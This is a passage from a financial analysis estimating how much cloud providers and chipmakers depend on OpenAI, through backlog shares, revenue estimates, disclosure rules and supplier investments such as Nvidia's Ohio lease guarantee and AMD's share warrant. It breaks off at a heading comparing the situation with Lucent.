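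These percentages could be too high or too low. The $300 billion is a press figure for the whole contract, and Oracle may not be able to count all of it as RPO if some of the capacity is optional or subject to conditions. OpenAI could also have other contracts with Oracle. According to the Wall Street Journal's July figures, Oracle would supply 6 gigawatts instead of 4.5. At the original price, that would be worth $400 billion, or 60% of the August backlog. Wheatley's "almost half" and S&P's earlier "roughly half" both fit $300 billion better. Either the extra capacity was not yet in the backlog, or it came at a much lower price.

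OpenAI's share of Oracle's current revenue is harder to estimate, but it must be smaller. Oracle's revenue was $19.35 billion in the quarter that ended in August, including $7.4 billion from its cloud infrastructure business, which rents out AI servers. Even if OpenAI had been that business's only customer, it would have accounted for 38% of Oracle's revenue.

The real share is probably well below that. Oracle's cloud infrastructure revenue rose 121% in a year, from about $3.3 billion, an increase of roughly $4 billion. If all of the increase had come from OpenAI, and OpenAI had paid nothing before, it would have supplied 21% of Oracle's revenue. Some of the increase came from other customers, although OpenAI may also have paid Oracle something in 2025.

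OpenAI's share of Oracle's revenue will rise once the large contract begins in 2027. The contract would bring in an average of $60 billion a year, nearly as much as all of Oracle's customers paid it in fiscal 2026. If Oracle's other revenue stayed at $67.4 billion, OpenAI would account for 47% of the total. The actual share may be lower, because Oracle has $364 billion of other contracts to deliver and its other revenue should grow. Still, OpenAI's share of Oracle's revenue could match its share of the backlog within a few years.

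Only about 13% of Oracle's backlog is due to become revenue within a year, compared with about 30% of Microsoft's, according to the investment blog cited earlier. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capex in the August quarter, more than its revenue in that period.

### Amazon

Amazon's $138 billion contract with OpenAI averages about $17 billion a year. The payments probably rise over the course of the contract, as they do in OpenAI's other contracts, so the average overstates what OpenAI pays Amazon now.

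In late 2025, Jefferies estimated that OpenAI accounted for 16% of Amazon's backlog, 39% of Microsoft's and 58% of Oracle's. Jefferies may have used a more complicated method, but announced contracts and published backlogs are enough to calculate nearly the same shares. Amazon had a backlog of $200 billion before its first OpenAI contract, worth $38 billion, which is 16% of the combined $238 billion. Adding OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's $392 billion gives $642 billion, of which OpenAI's share is 39%. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with Oracle is 57% of Oracle's November backlog.

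Microsoft later disclosed that the true share was about 45%. The estimate was six percentage points too low because it left out commitments OpenAI had already signed. An estimate for Amazon or Oracle could be wrong by a similar amount.

Applying the same method to Amazon's larger contract puts OpenAI's share of the backlog at no more than 41%. This assumes that Amazon's other customers still had $200 billion under contract and adds OpenAI's full $138 billion, for a total of $338 billion. Other customers have probably signed for more since then, during a period when all the large cloud providers reported more demand than they could meet. With $300 billion from other customers, OpenAI's share would be 32%. OpenAI has also used up some of the contract since November 2025, which lowers the share a little further.

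Amazon's dependence on OpenAI has therefore probably increased since Jefferies made its estimate, and may have roughly doubled. It is now less obvious that Amazon is the large provider with little exposure to OpenAI, as an investor could reasonably assume in late 2025.

### CoreWeave

In March 2025, CoreWeave announced a five-year contract with OpenAI worth nearly $12 billion, and in May it added a deal worth up to $4 billion through 2029 (Ludlow, 2025, *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal*). The contracts now total up to $22.4 billion, so later agreements added roughly $6.5 billion.

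OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave, worth up to $22.4 billion, average about $4.5 billion a year over five years. CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $8.3 billion a year, so OpenAI would have supplied 54% of it if all the contracts had already been running at their average rate. They probably weren't, because CoreWeave was still adding capacity, and the "up to" amounts include purchases OpenAI may never make. The percentage will also fall as CoreWeave delivers its contracts with Meta and other customers. The estimate suggests that OpenAI is a major customer, but its true share could be below 27%.

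Some of CoreWeave's revenue from Microsoft may also have come indirectly from OpenAI. Microsoft supplied nearly two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, Ludlow reports, and OpenAI then got most of its computing capacity from Microsoft. If Microsoft used some of the servers it rented from CoreWeave to serve OpenAI, CoreWeave depended on OpenAI even before the two signed a contract. Microsoft would have carried the risk that OpenAI wouldn't pay, but OpenAI's demand would still have affected whether Microsoft renewed its contracts with CoreWeave.

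Ludlow suggested in 2025 that the OpenAI contracts could reduce CoreWeave's reliance on Microsoft. The contracts did spread CoreWeave's revenue across more customers, but they also shifted part of its exposure from Microsoft, which has a top credit rating, to OpenAI, which loses money. Customer concentration doesn't measure this change in credit risk.

### Why the 10% rule reveals so little

A company that has to report a customer under the 10% rule must disclose how much revenue came from that customer and which part of the business earned it, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Companies under common control count as a single customer.

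The rule doesn't cover future revenue. A separate rule requires companies to disclose their RPO and roughly when they expect to recognize it as revenue, but not which customers it comes from. The 45% figure is public because Microsoft chose to announce it.

The 10% rule can miss how much a cloud provider depends on one customer for future revenue. Microsoft stated in its annual report that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in fiscal 2026. OpenAI accounted for 7.3% of that revenue, but probably for about 40% of Microsoft's contracted future revenue at the end of the year.

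That statement will probably change in 2027. If Microsoft's revenue grows 19% in fiscal 2027, it will reach $395 billion, and the 10% threshold will be $39.5 billion. OpenAI would pass it by continuing to bring in $10 billion a quarter. Microsoft signed the largest part of this business in October 2025, though news reports may describe passing the threshold as a sudden increase in dependence.

A customer crosses the rule's threshold sooner at a smaller supplier. CoreWeave had revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, so its threshold was about $0.5 billion, and OpenAI's first contract alone averages $2.4 billion a year. Oracle's threshold in fiscal 2026 was $6.7 billion. Payments under the $300 billion contract will easily exceed that once OpenAI begins making them.

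The 10% rule may never apply to OpenAI's contract with Amazon. Amazon's retail business brings its annual sales to well over $600 billion, so the threshold is above $60 billion, while OpenAI's contract averages $17 billion a year. OpenAI could become one of the largest customers of Amazon's cloud business without reaching that threshold.

The table puts the three measures together. A dash marks a figure that is missing from the filings and reports named above.

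| Provider | OpenAI's share of backlog | OpenAI's share of current revenue | Unpaid bills from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 45% in December 2025; 38% to 42% in September 2026 (estimate) | About 11% in July to September 2026 | $7.2 billion in September 2026 |
| Oracle | About 45% in August 2026 (estimate) | — (below 38%) | — |
| Amazon | At most about 41% (estimate) | — | — |
| CoreWeave | — (contracts of up to $22.4 billion) | — (perhaps as much as 54%) | — |

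## How much of chipmakers' revenue depends on OpenAI

Microsoft knows what OpenAI pays it because it bills OpenAI directly, but a chipmaker often doesn't know how much of its revenue depends on OpenAI. For example, OpenAI may rent servers that Oracle bought from a server maker, which bought the processors from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, calls companies that buy from Nvidia "direct customers" and companies that buy through them "indirect customers". In this example, the server maker is a direct customer, Oracle is an indirect customer, and OpenAI is neither because it only rents the servers.

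Nvidia's backlog doesn't help estimate how much of its revenue depends on OpenAI either. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia had only $3.2 billion of remaining performance obligations from contracts longer than a year, mostly for support and software. It therefore has no equivalent of the 45% of commercial backlog that Microsoft attributed to OpenAI.

Chipmakers have less to lose from unpaid bills than cloud providers do. Nvidia's customers generally pay shortly after delivery, although Nvidia sometimes gives buyers with investment-grade ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. If OpenAI stopped paying rent, its cloud providers would still owe Nvidia for the chips they had received, so Nvidia would mainly lose future orders.

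### What Nvidia's filings show

One direct customer provided 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Over the first half of the fiscal year, the three largest direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13%. Nvidia did not name the customer behind the quarterly 16%, but it is unlikely to be OpenAI. That customer spent about $15.4 billion in three months, more than OpenAI's revenue in all of 2025, and OpenAI owns few chips. A server maker or a large cloud company is more likely.

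Nvidia's sales may have become slightly less concentrated, although TMTPost's *英伟达客户集中度持续上升，前三大客户收入占比达44%*, a Chinese news item, describes its customer concentration as rising. The item compares the 44% of revenue from Nvidia's three largest customers with the 36% that the two largest provided in fiscal 2026. The share from the two largest fell from 36% to 31%. The item also compares the 70% of unpaid bills owed by five customers in July with 56% in January, but Nvidia's filing shows that the January figure covered only three customers. The three largest in July owed 49%.

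The share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from a few direct customers is also a poor guide to how much Nvidia depends on OpenAI. Dave Novosel, an analyst at the research firm Gimme Credit, told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's reliance on a few buyers was a significant risk, but that those buyers had plenty of cash. This suggests they can pay for chips they have already ordered, but a cloud company with plenty of cash may still stop buying chips if OpenAI stops renting them.

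In August 2025, Nvidia came the closest it has to disclosing OpenAI's importance. TechSpot reported that two indirect customers had each provided more than 10% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, and that an unnamed "AI research and development company" had provided a "meaningful" amount through direct and indirect channels. The unnamed company was probably OpenAI. A year later, Nvidia said that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" in that period, and that several labs were now expanding in parallel.

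In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), only three months after the August 2025 filing, management listed OpenAI as one of seven AI developers whose spending was growing. Nvidia has an interest in describing its demand as broad, but its sales figures do show a wider range of buyers. Nvidia divides its data center revenue between "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and everyone else. Hyperscale customers bought $60.1 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The others bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

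The second group also depends partly on OpenAI, because it includes AI clouds such as CoreWeave that rent their chips to OpenAI. OpenAI's demand reaches Nvidia through both groups, but the share from each is unknown.

### A rough estimate for Nvidia

The simplest estimate starts with the February plan's average spending of $120 billion a year. If half of that reached Nvidia, it would receive $60 billion a year. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, or $463 billion at an annual rate, so OpenAI's spending would account for about 13% of its sales.

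The assumption that half of OpenAI's compute spending reaches Nvidia is generous, because only about 40% of Oracle's rent covers computing equipment, and OpenAI also uses chips from AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras. If 30% reached Nvidia, OpenAI would account for 8% of Nvidia's revenue.

Timing is a bigger problem. Nvidia collects payment on delivery, so its sales in a given year depend on how much capacity OpenAI's suppliers add that year, and hardly at all on how much rent OpenAI pays them.

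A second estimate starts from gigawatts of new capacity. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about $27 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt. If Nvidia receives three-quarters of that, each new gigawatt brings it about $20.5 billion. The table compares the two methods. The gigawatt rows use the two growth paths described earlier, both of which reach 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030.

| Assumption | Nvidia's yearly sales due to OpenAI | Share of $463 billion |
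|---|---|---|
| $120 billion of yearly spending, half reaches Nvidia | $60 billion | 13% |
| $120 billion, 30% reaches Nvidia | $36 billion | 8% |
| $150 billion (the $750 billion projection), half reaches Nvidia | $75 billion | 16% |
| OpenAI adds 1.4 gigawatts (2026, if capacity grows 74% a year) | $29 billion | 6% |
| OpenAI adds 2.4 gigawatts (2027, same path) | $50 billion | 11% |
| OpenAI adds 5.6 gigawatts (the same amount every year) | $115 billion | 25% |

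All of these numbers are illustrative. For late 2026, a share of 6% to 13% seems most plausible, because cloud providers buy chips some months before a site opens, so Nvidia's sales already include chips for part of the 2027 capacity. A share of 25% would require OpenAI to add capacity about four times as fast as in 2025.

OpenAI's capacity rose by an estimated 1.3 gigawatts in 2025. The gigawatt method implies that this brought Nvidia about $27 billion, or 12% of its $215.9 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, which fits the "meaningful" amount in the August 2025 filing. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has doubled since then. Unless OpenAI's purchases also doubled, its share of that revenue fell, which would fit Nvidia's comment about other labs.

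OpenAI could become more important to Nvidia again. On the 74% path, OpenAI would add 12.7 gigawatts in 2030 alone, and Nvidia would sell about $260 billion of equipment for that capacity, more than half of Nvidia's current total sales. In 2025, Nvidia announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and said it planned to invest in the company. At $20.5 billion per gigawatt, the partnership would be worth about $205 billion, though it is a much weaker commitment than an order.

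A slowdown in OpenAI's expansion would also affect Nvidia sooner than the cloud providers, because Nvidia is paid for new capacity. Suppose OpenAI has 10 gigawatts and adds 4 in the next year. If it adds only 2 the year after, its total rent still rises, but Nvidia's sales connected to OpenAI fall by half. If it adds none, the cloud providers keep collecting rent on 14 gigawatts, but Nvidia sells nothing for OpenAI until the chips need replacing. Chip sales could therefore fall even if OpenAI honors every contract it has signed.

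Nvidia has made large supply commitments in the expectation that this won't happen. They grew from $95 billion in January 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. At its latest gross margin, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter on producing what it sells, so $390 billion would cover more than three years of production at the current rate, or about two years if sales rose 70%. Some agreements let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders, sometimes at a cost. Nvidia could easily absorb the loss of a customer worth 10% of sales while chips are scarce, but would find it much harder if it had already committed to that much growth.

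### AMD's first gigawatt

The first of the 6 gigawatts in AMD's agreement with OpenAI was due to start in the second half of 2026, and AMD has kept to that date. It began shipping its MI455X chip in volume in the third quarter, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said on November 3 that OpenAI had brought its first Helios racks (cabinets of connected MI455X chips) online, as had Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

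The "first racks" may be a very small part of a gigawatt. 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* that AMD expects revenue of $17 billion in the fourth quarter, $3.6 billion more than in the third. At the $15 billion per gigawatt that Barclays assumed, that increase would pay for only a quarter of a gigawatt, even if all of it came from OpenAI. AMD's revenue from AI chips could rise somewhat more than its total revenue if its PC business declines, but most of the first gigawatt will probably arrive in 2027.

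The agreement matters more to AMD's forecast for 2027. Su expects total revenue to grow more than 80%, with data centers providing about 80% of it, and AMD is planning for roughly 3 gigawatts of deployments across all its customers. AMD's 2026 revenue should be between $49 billion and $57 billion, assuming each of the first two quarters brought in between $9.2 billion, the figure from a year ago, and $13.4 billion, the third quarter's record. Growth of 80% would raise revenue to between $88 billion and $103 billion in 2027.

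If OpenAI takes 1.2 gigawatts that year, the even pace used in Barclays' calculation, it would account for 40% of the planned deployments and pay about $18 billion, directly or through a cloud company. That would be 17% to 20% of AMD's revenue and around 40% of its growth. If OpenAI takes only half a gigawatt, its share of AMD's revenue would fall to 7% or 8%.

AMD therefore probably depends more on OpenAI than Nvidia does, at least for 2027, mainly because AMD is much smaller. Some of AMD's other business could also depend on OpenAI, since Microsoft and Oracle both buy AMD's chips and rent capacity to OpenAI.

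An analyst asked Su whether customers would have the financing and land for 3 gigawatts. She replied that AMD had planned the deployments jointly with them and knew which data centers the chips were going to. This planning should reduce the risk of chips arriving before there is power to run them, but it is weaker evidence that the customers can keep paying for the later gigawatts.

### Broadcom's 10 gigawatts

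Broadcom helps other companies design their own AI chips, then has the chips manufactured and sells them to those companies. In October 2025, it agreed with OpenAI to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs. The two companies planned to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, told analysts in December 2025 to expect little revenue from the agreement in 2026 and most of it from 2027 to 2029.

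Any estimate of OpenAI's share of Broadcom's revenue is too high if it includes a $10 billion order that Broadcom announced in September 2025. Broadcom did not name the customer, and several news organizations credited the order to OpenAI. Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip business, said in October that OpenAI had not placed it, and in December Tan identified the customer as Anthropic.

*Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeno, was shipping by September 2026. Broadcom CEO Hock Tan said he was fairly confident that the company would ship $350 billion of AI chips to its large AI customers over the next two years. He connected that figure with about 30 gigawatts of capacity, not all of which would be running by the end of that period.

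If the $350 billion covers all 30 gigawatts, Broadcom receives about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI deploys its 10 gigawatts evenly from 2027 to 2029, Broadcom would receive about $39 billion a year from it, or 22% of the $175 billion a year Tan expects from these customers. At half that pace, OpenAI's share would be 11%. An even pace is probably too optimistic for 2027 because a company's first chip usually starts in small volumes, so OpenAI's share may be well below 22% at first.

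Financing is also uncertain. Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the company had partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion closed in June and paid for one gigawatt for Anthropic. At the same price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, more than OpenAI's February plan. As of September, most of that money had not been raised.

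Tan allowed for some of this in his forecast. He told analysts that Broadcom could ship "significantly more", but that he worried whether customers could put the chips to use on time. Memory shortages and delays in building data centers could hold them up. Broadcom would book the revenue for chips shipped to a half-built site, but the customer would have little reason to order the next batch.

OpenAI can also choose another partner. In September 2026 it disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, and Broadcom's shares fell. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, points out that Samsung may not have taken any work from Broadcom. But Broadcom's 10-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI lasts until 2029 and covers several generations of chips, of which Broadcom has delivered only the first.

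Cerebras sells directly to OpenAI, with no intermediate buyers. Its contract of more than $10 billion through 2028 averages over $3 billion a year. Cerebras is far smaller than AMD, so OpenAI is probably one of its largest sources of revenue. The payments also cover hosting, so Cerebras resembles a cloud provider as much as a chipmaker and has to build capacity before it gets paid.

### TSMC and the memory makers

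TSMC manufactures chips for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so it depends on OpenAI less directly than they do, and its risk is smaller. If OpenAI accounted for 10% of Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia bought a fifth of TSMC's output, OpenAI would account for 2% of TSMC's business through Nvidia. AMD and Broadcom would add to that. Which designer OpenAI chooses matters little to TSMC as long as the designer uses its factories. Samsung has its own factories, so its partnership with OpenAI could matter more to TSMC than a shift from Nvidia to Broadcom would.

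Memory makers are in a similar position. In July, Nvidia had $279 billion of supply commitments, mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities, with $267 billion due by January 2029. These commitments move part of the risk from memory makers to Nvidia, which would first have to use, resell or renegotiate the supplies if OpenAI's orders fell short. Broadcom doesn't supply memory with its chips, so memory makers don't have that protection for Jalapeno, and whoever buys the memory carries the risk.

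### Whether OpenAI's own chips reduce total spending

Optimists can argue that OpenAI's move to its own chips changes which suppliers it pays but not how much they receive in total. Some of the money clearly does shift between suppliers. OpenAI chose AMD's processors as the host CPUs (the general-purpose chips that manage the AI chips) for its first custom systems, so AMD earns something even when OpenAI uses Broadcom's AI chips instead of AMD's.

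The total depends on what OpenAI does with any savings. Tan claims that Jalapeno runs the most advanced models at half the cost of a GPU, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell. Broadcom benefits from that claim, but the figure is useful for an example. Suppose OpenAI's suppliers would spend $100 billion on Nvidia's GPUs, and OpenAI moves 40% of that to custom chips that do the same work for half the price.

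| | Spent on Nvidia's GPUs | Spent on custom chips | Total | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | $100 billion | — | $100 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI needs the same amount of work | $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | 100 |
| OpenAI spends the same amount of money | $60 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion | 140 |

Nvidia loses $40 billion of OpenAI's business in both cases, although it could sell those chips to someone else while they are scarce. Total spending falls only if OpenAI has enough compute. In September, OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute, and its spending projections rose after February while Jalapeno was in development, so the argument is probably right about the total for now. It would weaken if OpenAI had as much compute as it could use, or if investors limited its budget and asked for the savings back.

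The companies that manufacture the chips may gain if OpenAI switches from Nvidia's chips to custom ones. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so TSMC, the memory makers and other manufacturers receive only about $10 billion from $40 billion of its sales. Broadcom's margin is lower on custom chips than on its other products. If half the price of a custom chip went to production, manufacturers would receive $20 billion from $40 billion of sales. If OpenAI spent only $20 billion on custom chips, they would receive $10 billion, about the same as from $40 billion of Nvidia's sales. Most of OpenAI's saving would come out of Nvidia's profit.

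## Whether suppliers' investments in OpenAI inflate their own sales

Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft have invested in OpenAI, and AMD has offered OpenAI shares in AMD. OpenAI uses chips or cloud services from all four companies. Such arrangements, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys its products, are called circular financing. Critics worry that the suppliers are paying for part of the demand they report.

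Suppose a supplier invests $10 in a customer, which spends $8 of it on products that cost the supplier $2 to make. If the customer thrives, it later buys another $8 of products with its own earnings, and the supplier's stake doubles in value. If the customer fails, it buys nothing more and the stake becomes worthless.

| Supplier's position | After the first purchase | Customer thrives | Customer fails |
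|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cash | −$4 | +$2 | −$4 |
| Revenue reported so far | $8 | $16 | $8 |
| Value of the stake | $10 | $20 | $0 |
| Overall gain or loss | +$6 | +$22 | −$4 |

The supplier keeps the $8 of reported revenue even if the customer fails. It records the lost $10 separately as an investment loss, often in a later year, so its sales look strong until the customer stops ordering.

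The investment inflated those sales only if the products would otherwise have gone unsold. If another buyer was waiting, the supplier would have earned the $8 anyway, and a failure leaves it $10 worse off than if it had sold to that buyer and invested nothing. Nvidia is closer to that situation for now, because it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Its investments probably affect who gets the chips more than how many it sells, but that would change if the shortage ended.

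### How Nvidia's $100 billion became $30 billion

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent with OpenAI for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, which would have been about $10 billion per gigawatt. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, put the company's revenue opportunity at $40 billion per gigawatt for its newest systems (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). At that price, Nvidia's investment would have covered a quarter of OpenAI's purchases from it.

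Kress's $40 billion figure is also about twice the $20.5 billion derived earlier from Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs. If Kress is right, OpenAI could account for a larger share of Nvidia's future sales than the lower figure implies.

The letter did not oblige Nvidia to invest. Nvidia warned in a November securities filing that it might never sign a definitive agreement, and Kress told investors in December that it still hadn't, Fortune reported. By late January 2026 the negotiations were "on ice", according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

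Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, nevertheless said on January 31 that the company would join OpenAI's next funding round, potentially with "the largest investment we've ever made" (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026)). A day later he said of the $100 billion, "It was never a commitment" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026)).

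On February 27, OpenAI announced a $110 billion round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Tech Times describes Nvidia's part as ordinary equity with no deployment milestones, although OpenAI committed to new Nvidia capacity at the same time. The round closed on March 31 at $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so Nvidia's $30 billion buys about 3.5% of the company. Huang said in March that the original $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to go public.

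Nvidia probably did not pay the $30 billion all at once. Its filing for the quarter to July implies that it added only $17.9 billion, net, to all its private shareholdings combined between late January and late April.

Under the letter, Nvidia would have invested more each time OpenAI installed more Nvidia systems. Now that those milestones have been dropped, the investment is less directly tied to Nvidia's sales, because OpenAI can spend the money on salaries or another company's chips.

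### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's larger commitment to OpenAI is a guarantee, agreed in August 2026, to pay up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations at a campus that SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio, if OpenAI doesn't. Early reports had put the figure at up to $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% in intraday trading when that news came out in July (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*).

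Nvidia sets out the terms in its July-quarter filing. The guarantee covers parts of the lease and power payments for about 4.25 gigawatts, in nine phases. The guarantee for each phase takes effect when that phase's lease begins and shrinks over the 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal 2029. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems exclusively, with limited exceptions.

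The agreement also guarantees a minimum value for the site. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia covers the gap between that minimum and what the owner recovers by selling or re-leasing the site, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). This makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* denies that the company's guarantee of OpenAI's lease is circular financing, on the grounds that "OpenAI will pay the lease". The denial is correct as long as OpenAI pays, since no money then flows from Nvidia to its customer. But the guarantee is valuable because lenders doubt that OpenAI will pay, and Nvidia is taking on some of that risk to win an order, which affects its sales much as a loan to OpenAI would.

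Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At the 72% to 73% gross margin that Kress forecast for the coming fiscal year, even the lower figure would yield about $108 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the guarantee's maximum. But the guarantee doesn't cover those systems, which OpenAI or someone else still has to pay for.

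If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose future orders, the value of its OpenAI shares and possibly the guarantee payments at the same time. In *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that James Kisner of Water Tower Research calls Nvidia "double exposed" to falling chip sales and falling investments. The guarantee arguably adds a third exposure.

### AMD's warrant

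AMD gives OpenAI no money. Under the agreement described in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI received a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. That is about a tenth of the number of shares AMD already has. OpenAI earns the shares in stages:

- The first stage requires delivery of the first gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips.
- The last requires purchases of 6 gigawatts, by OpenAI or by others on its behalf.
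- AMD's share price must also reach set targets, which rise to $600 for the last stage.
- OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant, which expires in October 2030.

Only the first gigawatt was a binding order, so the warrant is largely an incentive to buy the other five. At $600 a share, the warrant's 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, more than the $90 billion Tunguz estimates OpenAI might pay for the hardware, so OpenAI would in effect get its chips for free. AMD's shareholders would bear the cost, but their shares would have roughly tripled in value from $203.71, the price after the deal's announcement.

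The deadline also encourages OpenAI to buy quickly. If it takes 1.2 gigawatts a year from the second half of 2026, the pace Barclays assumed, it will have only about 5 gigawatts by October 2030 and will lose the last stage.

OpenAI could sell AMD shares to help pay for AMD chips, in which case stock market investors would supply the cash. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes. Accounting rules generally have a similar effect, because a company deducts the value of shares it gives a customer from its revenue. But it uses the shares' value on the day it grants them. If AMD's shares have risen a lot since then, its reported revenue will overstate what it earned from OpenAI after allowing for the shares it gave away.

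### Microsoft's stake and the revenue-sharing payments

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in March 2026 and had invested $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI*. Its sales to OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June were twice that sum. Microsoft's investment may have funded much of what OpenAI bought from it in earlier years, but it can account for little of OpenAI's current purchases.

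Microsoft's stake in OpenAI affects Microsoft's profit more than its sales. Microsoft uses the equity method, under which an investor records its share of the other company's profits and losses. It booked a net loss of $2.7 billion on OpenAI in the nine months to March 2025 and a net gain of $5.9 billion in the same months a year later. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. When a company issues new shares at a high price, an existing owner's percentage falls but the company's assets grow. The owner can record a "dilution gain" if its part of those assets is larger than before.

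om.co describes this as marking the stake up to OpenAI's latest valuation, which is not quite how the equity method works. Microsoft doesn't revalue its shares every time new investors pay more. Still, the gain brought in no cash, and it depended on other investors' willingness to pay a high price. Microsoft reports it outside revenue, so it doesn't inflate the Azure figures.

Published accounts disagree on how long OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft last and whether they are capped. om.co reports that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, but does not state the total or cite a filing. The companies have revised their agreement, so some other accounts may describe older terms. The 2030 end date and the cap are therefore likely but not confirmed.

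The cap could matter more than the end date. Twenty percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion is $2.6 billion. Twenty percent of the $280 billion it forecast for 2030 would be $56 billion, more than twice the total Microsoft received from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. Unlike circular financing, these payments come from money OpenAI's customers spend, but they leave OpenAI with less to spend on compute.

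### Amazon's $50 billion

Tech Times reports that Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's February funding round, more than any other investor. OpenAI's contract with Amazon has grown by $100 billion, so the investment equals half of that increase, or about three years of payments at the contract's average rate.

Amazon therefore looks more like the supplier in the worked example than Nvidia or Microsoft does. OpenAI would probably have needed more cloud capacity anyway and could have bought it elsewhere. The investment may have won Amazon business that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft or Oracle, without creating much new demand. For Amazon's shareholders, the investment is still a cost of making the sale, and it doesn't appear in the cloud revenue figures.

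### How much of the $600 billion suppliers could be funding

Investments of $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, plus the $1.2 billion that Microsoft had yet to pay in March, come to about $81 billion. The table compares this total with OpenAI's February plan and adds AMD's warrant, valued at two share prices. It assumes that OpenAI spends all the money on compute and eventually earns all the AMD shares.

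| Supplier money included | Total | Share of $600 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft | $81 billion | 14% |
| Plus AMD's warrant at $203.71 a share | $114 billion | 19% |
| Plus AMD's warrant at $600 a share | $177 billion | 30% |

SoftBank, SB Energy's owner, put another $30 billion into the February round. Including its money would raise the first row to 19%.

Most of the $600 billion must therefore come from other sources, but supplier money matters much more in the early years. If OpenAI's capacity grows 74% a year and it pays Oracle's price, its compute would cost about $34 billion in 2026 and $59 billion in 2027. The suppliers' $81 billion would cover nearly 90% of that. OpenAI also has revenue and other investors, so it doesn't need to spend the suppliers' money on compute, but circular financing could inflate suppliers' sales most in these two years.

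Adding up suppliers' investments also leaves out the credit support they provide. The Ohio guarantee could help SB Energy borrow tens of billions of dollars, though it puts no cash into OpenAI. Nvidia has also promised to rent capacity from smaller cloud companies that buy its chips, which reassures their lenders. These commitments came to $32 billion in October, according to Osmonbekov. Some of those companies may rent chips to OpenAI. In August, Nvidia set up financing platforms with six investment firms, including BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure.

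However, the comparison overstates how much each supplier funds its own sales, because OpenAI can spend one supplier's money with another. For example, OpenAI could use Amazon's investment to pay Oracle for computing capacity. This would not increase Amazon's revenue, though the money would still return to the suppliers as a group.

Nvidia's $30 billion investment is also small compared with the sales the company hopes for. Nvidia estimates that if the Ohio site expands, OpenAI's commitments could be worth roughly $600 billion of Nvidia compute through 2030, or 20 times the investment. But that is as much as OpenAI planned in February to spend in total, including on buildings, electricity and other companies' chips. The estimate is plausible only if cloud companies buy many of the systems and recover the cost from OpenAI after 2030, or if OpenAI spends far more than it planned.

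### The comparison with Lucent

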